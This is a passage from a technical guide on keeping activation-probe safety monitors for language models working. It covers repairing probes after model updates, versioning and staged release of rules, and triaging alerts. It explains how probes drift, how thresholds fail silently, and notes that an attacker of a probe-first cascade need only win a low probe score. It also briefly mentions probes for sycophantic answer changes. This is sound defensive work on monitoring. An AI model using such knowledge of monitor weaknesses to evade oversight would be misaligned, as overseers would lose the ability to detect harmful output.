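### Mapping new activations back to old ones

Realignment leaves the probe alone and converts the new model's activations into approximations of the old model's. The team runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and looks for a matrix A that turns each new activation x′ into something close to the old activation x. There are two common ways to fit it, both usually after subtracting each model's average activation:

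- Ridge regression minimises Σ‖Ax′ − x‖² + λ‖A‖², where λ sets the penalty on large entries in A.
- Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same squared error without the penalty, but A may only rotate or reflect the activations, which keeps their lengths and angles.

In the swapped-coordinates example, A swaps the coordinates back, which is a reflection, so Procrustes can recover the original scores exactly. The map adds no computation when the rule runs, because w · (Ax′) equals (Aᵀw) · x′ and the team can compute the new weights Aᵀw once. Fitting the map requires activations from the old model, so the team should keep that model until the new one has passed its tests.

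Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations of probe and update, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. A repair succeeded if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. That test is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.68 would pass at 0.71, but the most fragile probes, those for personal information, recovered much more than it required. They had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the best maps returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

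Shire and Kim reached a less favourable conclusion. They realigned activations in 27 cases (nine from each of the two groups of public updates, and nine fine-tuned models) and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was more than 1.5 times its target or less than two-thirds of it in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A map can restore the ranking, and with it the AUROC, while the scores stay shifted relative to the old threshold. Duan's 111 probes had also lost much of their ranking before realignment, while none of Shire and Kim's had. Realignment therefore had little ranking to restore in Shire and Kim's experiment but could still disturb the scores.

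The natural remedy is to realign the activations and then reset the threshold. Alpman and Altun tested this in a harder setting, moving probes between six models from four families. They fitted Procrustes maps on 600 ordinary sentences and set thresholds on harmless prompts of the same kind as the test prompts. At a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, difference-of-means probes caught 81.1 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 86.0 per cent for probes trained on the new model. Logistic-regression probes caught only 50.7 per cent after the move, so the choice of probe affects how well a team can repair it later.

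#### Why a closer fit can give a worse probe

Alpman and Altun also found that Procrustes transferred probes best, although ridge regression and several more flexible methods reproduced activations on the ordinary sentences more closely. Probes moved with Procrustes had an average AUROC of 0.88 over four tasks, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the alternatives. The order was the same with 20,000 sentences.

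The ridge penalty explains much of this. Suppose an update changes nothing, so the ideal map leaves every activation as it is. Ridge regression instead multiplies the activations along each main direction of variation by:

v / (v + λ)

Here v is the sum of squares of the fitting texts' activations along that direction. With λ = 10, a direction with v = 100 keeps 91 per cent of its size, and one with v = 1 keeps 9 per cent. The fit still looks good because the strong directions account for nearly all the variation, but a probe may depend on a weak one. In Alpman and Altun's data, the strongest quarter of directions held 97.3 per cent of the variation in ordinary sentences, but about 40 per cent of the probe for mathematical difficulty lay outside that quarter.

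A rotation is not always enough. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on models still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. In its tests, rotation alone recovered about half of the drift, and full recovery needed a map that also changed lengths or angles. In Shire and Kim's comparison of ridge and Procrustes, the better method depended on the probe's regularisation. A team with some labelled examples should try both maps and keep whichever detects more at the intended false-positive rate.

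How well the map works also depends on the texts used to fit it. After centring, 600 sentences can cover at most 599 of the thousands of directions in a typical activation, so the fit has no data on the rest. When Alpman and Altun replaced 600 encyclopedia-style sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and several languages, the AUROC of difference-of-means probes for prompt injection rose from 0.781 to 0.887 on an outside test set. Unlabelled prompts from the test domain raised it to 0.914.

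### Retraining on the stored texts

Retraining means running the original texts through the new model, collecting the activations and fitting a new probe. This takes little compute for a linear probe, and Alpman and Altun recommend it whenever the training texts still exist. In their experiments, a probe carried over from another model did about as well as one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model, depending on the task. A team with a few hundred stored examples would therefore gain little from realignment.

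Duan's retrained probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC, and retraining may even produce a better probe than the original. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares truth probes trained separately on Qwen2.5's base and chat models. With 100,000 labels, the chat models' probes had 13% to 40% lower error than the base models' probes across all seven model sizes. On the OLMo-3 models, probes for the post-trained versions also did better at every number of labels tested. An old probe that keeps its accuracy through an update can therefore still be less accurate than a new one.

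Testing takes the most work. A retrained probe has new weights and a new range of scores, so it needs a new threshold and the full set of release tests. In a detector such as GAVEL's, one network scores every element, so retraining it can also change the behavior of rules that were working correctly.

Stored labels may be wrong for the new model if the rule concerns the model's own behaviour. Alpman and Altun tested probes that predict whether a model will change its answer to agree with a user. Logistic-regression probes had an AUROC of 0.82 when tested on the model they were trained on, but 0.62 when transferred from another model. The models often disagreed about which prompts made them change their answers, so part of the drop came from the labels. Before retraining such a rule, the team has to generate replies to the saved prompts with the new model and label them.

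Sometimes the updated model's activations no longer contain the information the rule needs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a training method that pushed activations towards a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Even newly trained probes lost accuracy on the resulting activations. A new threshold, map or retrained probe can't recover information that is missing from the activations it uses. The team can try another layer, but if that fails, it needs a text monitor or a change to the model's training.

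### Designs meant to need less repair

Some designs try to make a probe's inputs more stable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos describe each text by its angular distances from a fixed list of example texts, called anchors. The distance between activations u and v is:

arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, the probe takes 300 distances as input, regardless of the model's size. The main version joins the activations from many layers into one vector before measuring the angles.

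A rotation of the whole activation space does not change these angles. In the swapped-coordinates example, the threat at (4, 1) and the harmless text at (1, 2) are 49 degrees apart. After the swap they are at (1, 4) and (2, 1), still 49 degrees apart. The comparison works only if the team recomputes the anchor's activation with the new model, because comparing the threat's new activation with the anchor's old one gives about 12 degrees.

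Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals and measured how far AUROC fell.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, many layers | Anchors, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 | 0.040–0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 | 0.065–0.130 |

The multi-layer version clearly held up better, but the angle argument does not explain why. These results used anchor activations from the old model, and recomputing those activations with the new model often made the multi-layer probes worse. The single-layer version did no better than an ordinary probe on the larger model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reading several layers. An ordinary probe that reads the same layers together would be a useful comparison.

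Anchors work less well than Procrustes for moving a rule to a different model. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a difference-of-means probe using anchors and all layers caught 40.6 per cent of unsafe requests at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about half as many as the same kind of probe caught when moved with Procrustes. The results after fine-tuning are AUROCs, which don't measure performance at a particular threshold, so a team that uses anchors still has to check its threshold after each update.

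Another option is to train the probe on a base model and reuse it on every model developed from that base. Tsatsos's base-model probes kept their AUROC on distilled and chat models, and on a second collection of 2,474 prompts it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. *The base case* says in its full title that probes trained on the base model withstand later training best. According to Shire and Kim's account of its results, the ranking held but the threshold drifted, and it drifted more after updates to the base model than after updates to a model that already had assistant training. A base-model probe may therefore save retraining, but it needs a new threshold for each successor.

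*Fighting the drift*, an anonymous submission, followed probes through three stages of training on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the performance gap between old and retrained probes appeared after the supervised stage, when the model learns from example answers. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap, but sometimes performance levelled off below that of a retrained probe or fell below that of the original probe left unchanged. Teams that reuse base-model probes should therefore compare them with retrained ones, especially after the supervised stage.

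GAVEL keeps its rules and examples as text and trains a new detector for each model, so it needs frequent retraining but never has to map activations.

### Choosing a repair

Most of these repairs depend on stored reference data, so the team should restrict who can change the data and verify its content hashes before each use. After any repair, the team repeats the regression tests before releasing the rule as a new version. The table below combines the published results with inferences about composed rules and separate products.

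| Symptom after the update | Repair | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate has moved, AUROC is steady | Re-set the threshold | Harmless prompts that resemble live traffic |
| False-positive rate is wrong in one product only | Set a separate threshold for that product | Harmless prompts from that product |
| Detection is too low after a re-set | Retrain, then set a new threshold | Labelled training texts and harmless prompts |
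| AUROC has fallen and the training texts exist | Retrain, then set a new threshold | Labelled training texts and harmless prompts |
| AUROC has fallen and the training texts are gone | Realign, then re-set the threshold | Varied unlabelled texts, activations from both models and harmless prompts |
| The model's own behaviour has changed | Label new replies, retrain and set a new threshold | Saved prompts and time for labelling |
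| One element of a combined rule has drifted | Repair the element and remeasure every rule that uses it | The element's texts and whole harmless conversations |
| AUROC stays low after retraining | Try other layers, then a text monitor | Labelled examples |

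## Versioning and releasing rules

Repairing a rule creates a second version of it. An analyst investigating an alert needs to know which version raised it, and an engineer may need to restore the old one within minutes. Security teams handle both needs with detection as code, which means keeping rules as files in version control, with review, automated tests and automated release.

### Detection as code in security teams

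NVISO describes a rule repository kept in Git, which records every change to the files. Each rule has its own folder, with a metadata file and one file for each product that runs the rule. The metadata include the rule's permanent identifier, version number, data sources, blind spots and known false positives. Other folders hold tests, release scripts and shared components such as parsers, which split raw log lines into named fields.

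A change to a rule typically goes through these steps:

1. An engineer edits a copy of the rule and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the main copy.
2. Scripts check the format, the query and the version number, and run the rule's tests.
3. A colleague reviews the change.
4. After the merge, another script installs the rule in the live system.
5. The team monitors how often the rule fires, and restores an earlier version from Git if the new one causes trouble.

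In *The Engineer's Guide to Elastic Detections as Code*, Forte and Ignatovych describe a script for products from the security company Elastic. It installs rules in production whenever someone merges a changed rule file into the main branch. They also show how to add a test that rejects any custom rule without a tag naming the team responsible for its alerts. A similar test could reject an activation rule without a benign reference set.

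An automated check can accept an invalid rule. Elastic's tool can build its list of valid data fields from the rules themselves, but Forte and Ignatovych warn that it then accepts any field a query uses. They suggest running the query on real data in a development environment and linking the result in the pull request.

NVISO also publishes a script that blocks a merge unless the engineer has raised the rule's version number. Release scripts like this one need tests too. As written, it would accept a change from 1.2.0 to 0.3.0, because a higher middle number is enough to pass even if the first number has fallen.

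The version number also goes into every alert, so an engineer can search the repository's history for it and recover the exact query that fired. NVISO labels releases of the whole collection by date, as in `release-2025-08-03`.

### What the version number means

NVISO adapts semantic versioning, a three-part numbering scheme from software. Nobody appears to have published one for activation rules, so the last column below is a suggestion.

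| Part | NVISO's meaning | Suggested meaning for an activation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Major (**1**.4.0) | A significant change to the rule's logic, or to something it depends on, such as a log parser | The scores change, for example because of a new model, layer or set of probe weights |
| Minor (1.**4**.0) | An improvement, such as new investigation steps or a faster query | The scores stay the same, but different conversations raise alerts |
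| Patch (1.4.**0**) | A fix that leaves the core logic alone | Only the documentation changes |

A new parser is the closest equivalent to a new base model, because both change a rule's inputs without changing its text. NVISO's other categories require more judgement. For example, adding a forgotten alternative to a predicate could count as a fix or a change of logic. Under the suggested scheme, a script can determine which version number must increase by checking which fields have changed.

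### An example manifest

A manifest is a file that lists everything in a version. The made-up example below is for a phishing rule built like GAVEL's, on an imaginary model. Each content hash is shortened to four characters.

| Field | Example | Why the version must fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `7c1e` | Links all versions of the rule |
| Version | 1.4.0 | Appears in every alert |
| Predicate and window | Create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information); whole conversation | Determines which combinations fire |
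| Model revision | `example-8b`, weights `4be1` | New weights produce different activations |
| Adapter | `support-v3`, `a07c` | Fine-tuning also changes the activations |
| Chat template and system text | `91d2` | The text around a message affects its activations |
| Tokeniser | `c3f8` | The same words may become different tokens |
| Number format | bfloat16 | Some formats can't represent some models' activations |
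| Layers | Attention outputs, 13 to 26 | Different layers hold different information |
| Token position | Every token of the model's reply | Rules that read different tokens can drift in opposite directions |
| Pooling | Highest probability in the window | An average would give different results on long conversations |
| Input scaling | `58aa` | The wrong means would shift every score |
| Detector weights | `e19b` | Retraining with another seed gives a different detector |
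| Thresholds | Create content 0.82; click 0.74; provide 0.78; personal information 0.80 | Set the operating point |
| Training set | `0d67` | Identifies the texts and their provenance records |
| Benign reference set | `b42e` | Identifies the conversations behind the false-positive rate |
| Test results | 0.02 per cent of harmless conversations flagged | Give later versions something to compare with |
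| Previous version | 1.3.2 | Tells engineers what to restore |

A Sigma rule needs the identifier, version, logic and log source fields, but it has no equivalent of the fields from model revision through benign reference set.

The manifest can't fix the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, because it changes with demand. Rounding in the model's calculations varies with batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three open models, varying the batch size and number format. When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076 per cent of verdicts changed. During generation, rounding sometimes changed which token the model chose, so the two runs produced different text. In those cases, 12.9 per cent of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15 per cent where the tokens matched. To reproduce an alert about a reply,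 an engineer should therefore feed the stored reply through the model instead of generating it again.

The number format needs its own field. Gemma-3-4B's activations grew too large for float16 to represent, and three of the four layers Khatri recorded contained only invalid values. In most programming languages, comparing an invalid value with a threshold returns "false", so a rule reading those layers could stop firing without an error message.

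### Three changes to the rule

Suppose the team makes three changes to version 1.4.0, one after another.

| Change | Tests | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Add "grant or approve" as an alternative in the predicate | Examples of each branch; benign reference set; hard negatives | 1.5.0 |
| Raise the threshold for "create content" from 0.82 to 0.88 | Harmful examples of each kind; benign reference set | 1.6.0 |
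| Replace the base model | All release and regression tests | 2.0.0 |

The first change adds the missing directive to the formula of GAVEL's phishing rule as another alternative joined by OR. This can only add alerts, so false positives are the main concern. If the team saved every element's scores from the last test, it can compute the new verdicts without rerunning the model.

Raising the threshold can only remove alerts, so the team mainly needs to check what the rule now misses. If several rules share one threshold for "create content", as four of GAVEL's nine might, the team must retest all of them and give each a new version number when that threshold changes. NVISO has a similar requirement for its content packs, which are groups of rules released together. Its script blocks a change to a rule unless the engineer also raises the version of every pack that contains the rule.

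A new base model normally needs both a new adapter and a repaired rule. The version becomes 2.0.0 even if the team keeps the old detector, because the same conversation now gets different scores.

### Silent running beside the live rule

In silent running, a new version scores live traffic and records what it would have flagged, but raises no alerts and takes no action. The team can then compare the new version's results with those of the live version.

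The comparison between versions should cover individual conversations as well as totals. Suppose the live version flags 200 of a million conversations and the new one flags 210, with 150 in common. The total rises by only 5 per cent, but 110 verdicts change. Analysts can read those 110 conversations to judge whether the new version is better. In Khatri's experiments, the change in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

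Silent running measures false alarms much faster than misses. By Berlin's planning formula, a team needs about 80,000 harmless conversations to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.02 per cent to within half its value. A service with a million conversations a day handles that many in about two hours. But if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, those two hours include only about eight harmful ones, so the team still needs stored examples to measure detection. It should also run the comparison for longer than two hours, because traffic varies by time of day and between weekdays and weekends.

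If the live rule stops the model, the silent version can't run on what would have followed, so its count for stopped conversations may be too low.

To silently test a rule for a new base model, the team also has to run that model on copied traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related method for forecasting how often a new model will produce disallowed content. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply for each of a set of past GPT-5.5 conversations, then labelled the replies automatically. In a test of the method on GPT-5.5 itself, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. A team could score such replies with its retrained rule before release, although the earlier replies in each conversation would still come from the old model.

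### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a detection update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

CrowdStrike's sensor, the program that runs on customers' computers, receives new detection rules in files separate from its code. In February 2024, the company added a type of rule for attacks that abuse communication between Windows programs. The type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no trouble at first because the test rules and the first live ones had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so the sensor didn't have to read that field.

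One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator, which checks rules before release, approved it because the definition specified 21 fields. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

| What was missing | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|
| A check that the code supplied as many fields as the definition listed | The build software now checks the number |
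| A check in the sensor before it read a field | The sensor now checks how many inputs it has |
| A test with a specific value in the 21st field | Automated tests now use a specific value in every field |
| A validator that knew what the sensor really supplied | New checks reject rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies |
| A trial of each new rule in the software that interprets it | Every new rule now goes through additional testing before release |
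| A staged release | New rules go to a small test group and then to successively larger ones |

An activation rule can have the same kind of mismatch between its manifest and the running server, but the mismatch may not cause a crash. In many models, every layer's vectors have the same length, so a probe that receives layer 17 instead of layer 16 still produces a score, and a check on the number of inputs passes. A more useful check runs a few stored prompts on the live server whenever it loads the rule and compares their scores with the expected ones, allowing for small rounding differences. Together, the prompts should trigger every branch of the predicate, since an untested branch could hide a fault, as CrowdStrike's 21st field did.

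### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a new version first handles a small share of traffic, and the team increases that share only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike now waits after each increase to check for crashes, slow performance and jumps in false positives, and withdraws the rule if problems appear. It also lets customers choose when and where to install new rules.

A small first stage can reveal crashes and large numbers of wrongly blocked replies within minutes, but it measures a low false-positive rate slowly. If the stage covers 1 per cent of a million daily conversations, the rule reads 10,000 a day. A rule that flags 0.02 per cent of those raises about two alerts a day, and collecting the 80,000 conversations from the earlier calculation would take eight days. Running the rule silently on all traffic gives the same information sooner, so it makes sense to do that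 first and use the staged release to test the rule's actions.

Engineers roll back a minor version by reloading the previous manifest and the files it lists. A major version can be harder to roll back. For example, version 1.6.0 of the phishing rule reads the old base model, so engineers can restore it only if they also restore that model. While the new model replaces the old one in stages, both versions of the rule have to run, each on its own model. The server should compare the model's hash with the one in the rule's manifest and not load the rule if they differ.

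A rollback also does not catch the harmful conversations that the faulty version missed. The team can run the restored rule on conversations from that period if the privacy policy allows keeping them.

### What AI laboratories have published

Google and OpenAI both use activation probes in public products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* states that its findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. It gives the probes' designs and test results, but describes the layer they read only as one from the middle of the model.

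In July 2026, OpenAI introduced what it calls activation classifiers on two of its three GPT-5.6 models. When a classifier's result suggests that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply for a separate check, then either blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model, and did so again for GPT-6 Astra in September. Under the numbering suggested above, the classifiers therefore had a new major version within about two months.

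The pause makes a false alarm less disruptive, since a harmless user gets a short delay instead of a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, makes the same argument for a two-stage design in which one classifier screens every exchange and another, which uses more compute, examines only the exchanges the first one flags. The first classifier can flag more traffic because its alerts don't lead directly to refusals. The paper also reports that combining linear probes with separate text classifiers improved detection. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes this to the two methods detecting different things.

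Before a release, OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It later reported no material regressions on those it evaluated. These tests cover the model and its safeguards together, so they can't show whether the activation classifiers became better or worse.

The published detection rates have the same limitation. OpenAI reports that, on a deliberately difficult test set, its whole monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives no separate rates for the activation classifiers and no false-positive rate alongside these figures.

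No laboratory appears to have published the false-positive rate of an activation rule on live traffic, or its procedures for numbering, silently running and rolling back such rules. OpenAI, for example, keeps a fuller internal report on Astra's safeguards and withholds details that could help attackers. An attacker might well benefit from knowing a probe's layer and threshold, but would learn much less from the length of a silent run or the conditions for a rollback, so laboratories could publish their release procedures at less risk than those probe details.

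## Triaging alerts and false positives

Once a rule is live, someone has to decide which of its alerts matter. Security teams call this triage and have far more experience with it than anyone who runs activation rules.

### What analysts face

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-person security team of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Between 2018 and 2022, the centre's network monitor raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. The researchers sorted 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months of that period by cause.

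| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack: an intruder got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger: a correct match with a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01 per cent is a share of alerts, not of attacks. Only three successful attacks produced those 1,114 alerts, and one of them produced 1,101. Another produced a single alert, on a day with almost 25,000 alerts.

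The 49 per cent includes about 2.7 million benign triggers that were notices about logging failures or new network addresses. Without them, legitimate activity that looked like an attack made up about 30 per cent of all alerts. More than half of that activity came from outside companies testing the centre's defences. These shares come from one unusually open research network, where software blocked many of the attackers without an analyst's help.

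Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in Britain. The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst, who said 99 per cent of the team's alarms were false but the team still had to look at them. The survey answers varied widely. One person found a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran nonetheless cite the 99 per cent figure as what analysts in general describe.

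Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99 per cent were benign triggers, which they distinguish from false alarms, in which no security event took place. The boundary can be hard to draw. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an SQL injection alarm. The rule correctly matched the words, but nobody was attacking a database. An element called "threaten" has the same ambiguity when it fires on a villain's lines in a play, so its definition should state whether fictional threats count.

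Long runs of false alerts may also make people worse at spotting real ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people practised on simulated alarms. Those whose practice set had 52 per cent real threats later caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than those whose set had 12 per cent. Most activation rules would produce a far lower share of true alerts than either set on ordinary traffic.

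### Five causes and their fixes

For an activation rule, "false positive" covers at least five different problems. Real probes have flagged requests like the Python question below, but the other examples are invented.

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe misread the concept | A threat detector fires on a question about how to kill a Python process | The text contains no threat | Add similar harmless texts to the training data and retrain |
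| The concept is present but the use is legitimate | A company asks for a fake phishing email to train its own staff | Every element is present, and the company has permission | Make an exception for that account, or show the permission in the alert |
| The predicate is too broad | A charity's newsletter with a donation link sets off the phishing rule | Every element is present, but the text isn't a violation | Add an element, such as pretending to be another organisation |
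| The threshold has drifted | A solicitor's notice that used to score below the threshold now scores above it | Many similar alerts began on the day of a model update | Re-set the threshold or repair the probe |
| The label is wrong | An analyst closes a politely worded extortion letter as harmless | A second reader disagrees | Correct the label and check others from the same source |

In the last row, the alert was right and the team would have counted it as a false positive by mistake.

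The wrong fix for a false positive can weaken the rule. Suppose an engineer adds a simulated phishing email, written for staff training, to the detector's harmless examples. A criminal's phishing email could have the same wording, so retraining would make the detector miss real attacks. The company's permission makes the training request legitimate, but the text may not mention it. An exception for a particular account works much like the method of Yang and colleagues, who identified alerts from security tests by the testing companies' known network addresses.

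Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain why security teams usually choose an exception. The team rarely has the authority to stop the harmless activity. Rewriting the rule takes work and may be impossible if the log contains nothing that distinguishes harmless activity from harmful activity. Lowering the alert's severity leaves just as many alerts, and deleting the rule loses its coverage. Exceptions tend to accumulate, so each one needs a recorded reason.

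An overly broad predicate needs a different remedy, because its false alerts come from many unrelated accounts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network traffic rules gave analysts significantly more unnecessary work when they looked for a generalised trait of malicious behaviour, or for a proxy for it. GAVEL's elections rule has the same weakness because it has no element for propaganda. An engineer who adds an element to narrow such a rule has to check how many real violations it then misses.

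Wrong labels can survive for a long time. The most persistent "attacker" in Yang and colleagues' data, active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's team also suspects that labelling errors explain some of its detectors' poor results.

Analysts may reach the right verdict without knowing why. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a field study in which 12 staff at a security centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were correct in 83 per cent of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small, but the result matters because an engineer can't choose among the five fixes from a verdict of "harmless" alone. It is sensible to have analysts choose a cause from a fixed list,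 and to have a second analyst confirm it before anyone changes the rule.

### What an alert should contain

An analyst needs enough information to tell these causes apart. The invented alert below comes from a phishing rule like GAVEL's and concerns the charity newsletter.

| Content | Example | What it helps the analyst decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and version | Phishing 2.0.0, with a link to its manifest | Whether the alerts began with a new version |
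| Elements that fired | Create content 0.93 (threshold 0.88); click or enter 0.91 (threshold 0.74) | Which part of the rule to check |
| Rule score | 0.92 | Which alerts to read first |
| Token-level trace | "Click or enter" rises at "Donate now" | Which words to read |
| Surrounding text | The user's request and the paragraph around the link | Whether the use is legitimate |
| Context | A registered charity's account; three similar alerts this month | Whether this is a recurring harmless case |
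| Action taken | None; the reply went to the user | How urgent the case is |

The rule score is the geometric mean of the two element probabilities. It is useful for sorting the queue, but it doesn't measure the chance that the conversation is harmful. An alert can score 0.92 even when nearly all of that rule's alerts are false.

The trace should cover every element, including those the predicate doesn't use. Rozenfeld and colleagues published a trace from the middle of a simulated tax scam in which the detected elements were building trust, taxation and personal information. Their tax rule requires taxation and a threat, so an analyst who saw only this passage would have to look for the threat elsewhere in the conversation. But the elements for building trust and personal information would already suggest a scam.

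An analyst learns much less from a single probe's score. If a misuse probe scores an email at 0.92, the analyst knows that the email resembles the harmful training examples but not how. Alahmadi and colleagues found a similar problem with commercial tools that hide their detection logic and describe an alarm in one general sentence. Analysts had to research each alarm themselves, and some stopped trusting the tools. One said he couldn't have "really high respect" for a product that wouldn't explain why it had fired.

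Many single probes can still produce a token-level trace, because they score each token before combining the scores. An analyst can also delete a suspicious phrase and run the text again, which is how McKenzie and colleagues discovered that their high-stakes probe was reacting to the word "emergency". Neither method gives the analyst a label for what the probe detected. The highest-scoring token also may not be the one that caused the alert, since a token's activation contains information from earlier in the text.

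Some probes smooth their scores, which moves the peak again. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a running average so that one odd token can't raise a flag:

smoothed score = α × current token's score + (1 − α) × previous smoothed score

An earlier Anthropic probe smoothed its token scores with α = 0.5. At that setting, if the raw scores jump from 0 to 1 and stay there, the first three smoothed scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. A rule with a threshold of 0.8 would not fire until the third token, so the alert should include the raw scores as well as the smoothed ones.

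How much text to show depends partly on privacy. A reasonable arrangement is to show the flagged passage with names masked, and to let an analyst open the rest of the conversation only after recording a reason. Showing too little can also make triage harder. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said analysts found it harder to judge alarms without access to a customer's classified network diagrams.

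Grouping similar alerts shortens the queue but can destroy evidence. At the Illinois centre, the monitor combined an attacker's scans of many machines into one alert and dropped the list of machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52 per cent of the alerts until they matched the alerts with separate connection records, which the centre deleted after two years. A team that groups activation alerts should keep each conversation's identifier and trace for as long as its privacy policy allows.

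### Letting software decide the easy cases

Because most alerts are false when harmful conversations are rare, a team can save much of its analysts' time by having a second detector read them first. The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds, t₀ and t₁, on the probe's score s:

- If s ≤ t₀, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If t₀ < s < t₁, a language model reads the prompt and decides.
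- If s ≥ t₁, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

Here is an invented example with a million conversations, 100 of them harmful.

| Probe score | What happens | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or lower | Cleared | 919,800 | 5 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.9 | A language model reads it | 80,000 | 35 |
| 0.9 or higher | Flagged | 100 | 60 |

Suppose the language model flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations it reads and 32 of the 35 harmful ones. Analysts then receive 900 false alerts and 92 true ones. With a single threshold at 0.2 and no language model, they would receive 80,100 false alerts and 95 true ones.

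Google's team found that sending about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The combination can do better because the two make different mistakes. For example, Flash flagged more of the short hard negatives than the probe did, while the probe missed more of the multi-turn attacks. Results got worse when Flash received more than the optimal share of cases.

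The size of this gain is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, and the team chose the best setting from the test results. The cost saving is much clearer. The paper reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although passing on 8 per cent of cases would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash if all prompts cost the same to read. The two figures may describe different settings, or the probe may have passed on mostly short prompts.

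Anthropic had tested a simpler design in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used one threshold to screen for requests about biological weapons. The system cleared every prompt below it and sent the rest to a classifier built from a model as large as the one it protected. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, they calculated the cost as:

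total cost = cost of probe + f × cost of large classifier

Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on to the large classifier. The paper puts the probe's compute at about 0.1 per cent of the large classifier's, an illustrative figure because the real one is confidential. If the probe passes on 5 per cent of prompts, the total is about 5.1 per cent of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every prompt.

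The best lightweight detectors cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. At some settings, the probe and the large classifier together did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the probe cleared many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, and few harmful ones that it would have caught. They also suggested the three-way split that Google's team later used.

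These results come from a fixed set of test prompts, and the attacks among them were written against other systems. Someone attacking the cascade only needs to get a low score from the probe, because the large classifier never processes what the probe clears. Testers did attack Anthropic's later system directly. In an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious weakness but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

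Anthropic also ran that system on real traffic for a month from December 2025 without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second check, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Nearly all of the 55,000 were probably harmless, which puts the probe's own false-positive rate close to 5.5 per cent. That rate is far too high for alerts that go straight to analysts.

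After the second check, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, so a high probe score can outweigh a moderately low classifier score. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, describes screening in stages at the leading laboratories Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

These cascades decide whether to block a reply, and none of these papers tests using one to sort an analyst's queue. A language model that reads the text should be good at dismissing alerts in which the probe misread a concept, but it can't recognise an authorised phishing exercise unless the system also gives it the account's permissions. Any explanation it writes will describe its own reading of the text, not what the probe detected. The share of traffic the probe passes on is also worth tracking, because a sudden rise from 5 to 15 per cent may mean the threshold has drifted.

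### Turning a false positive into a test

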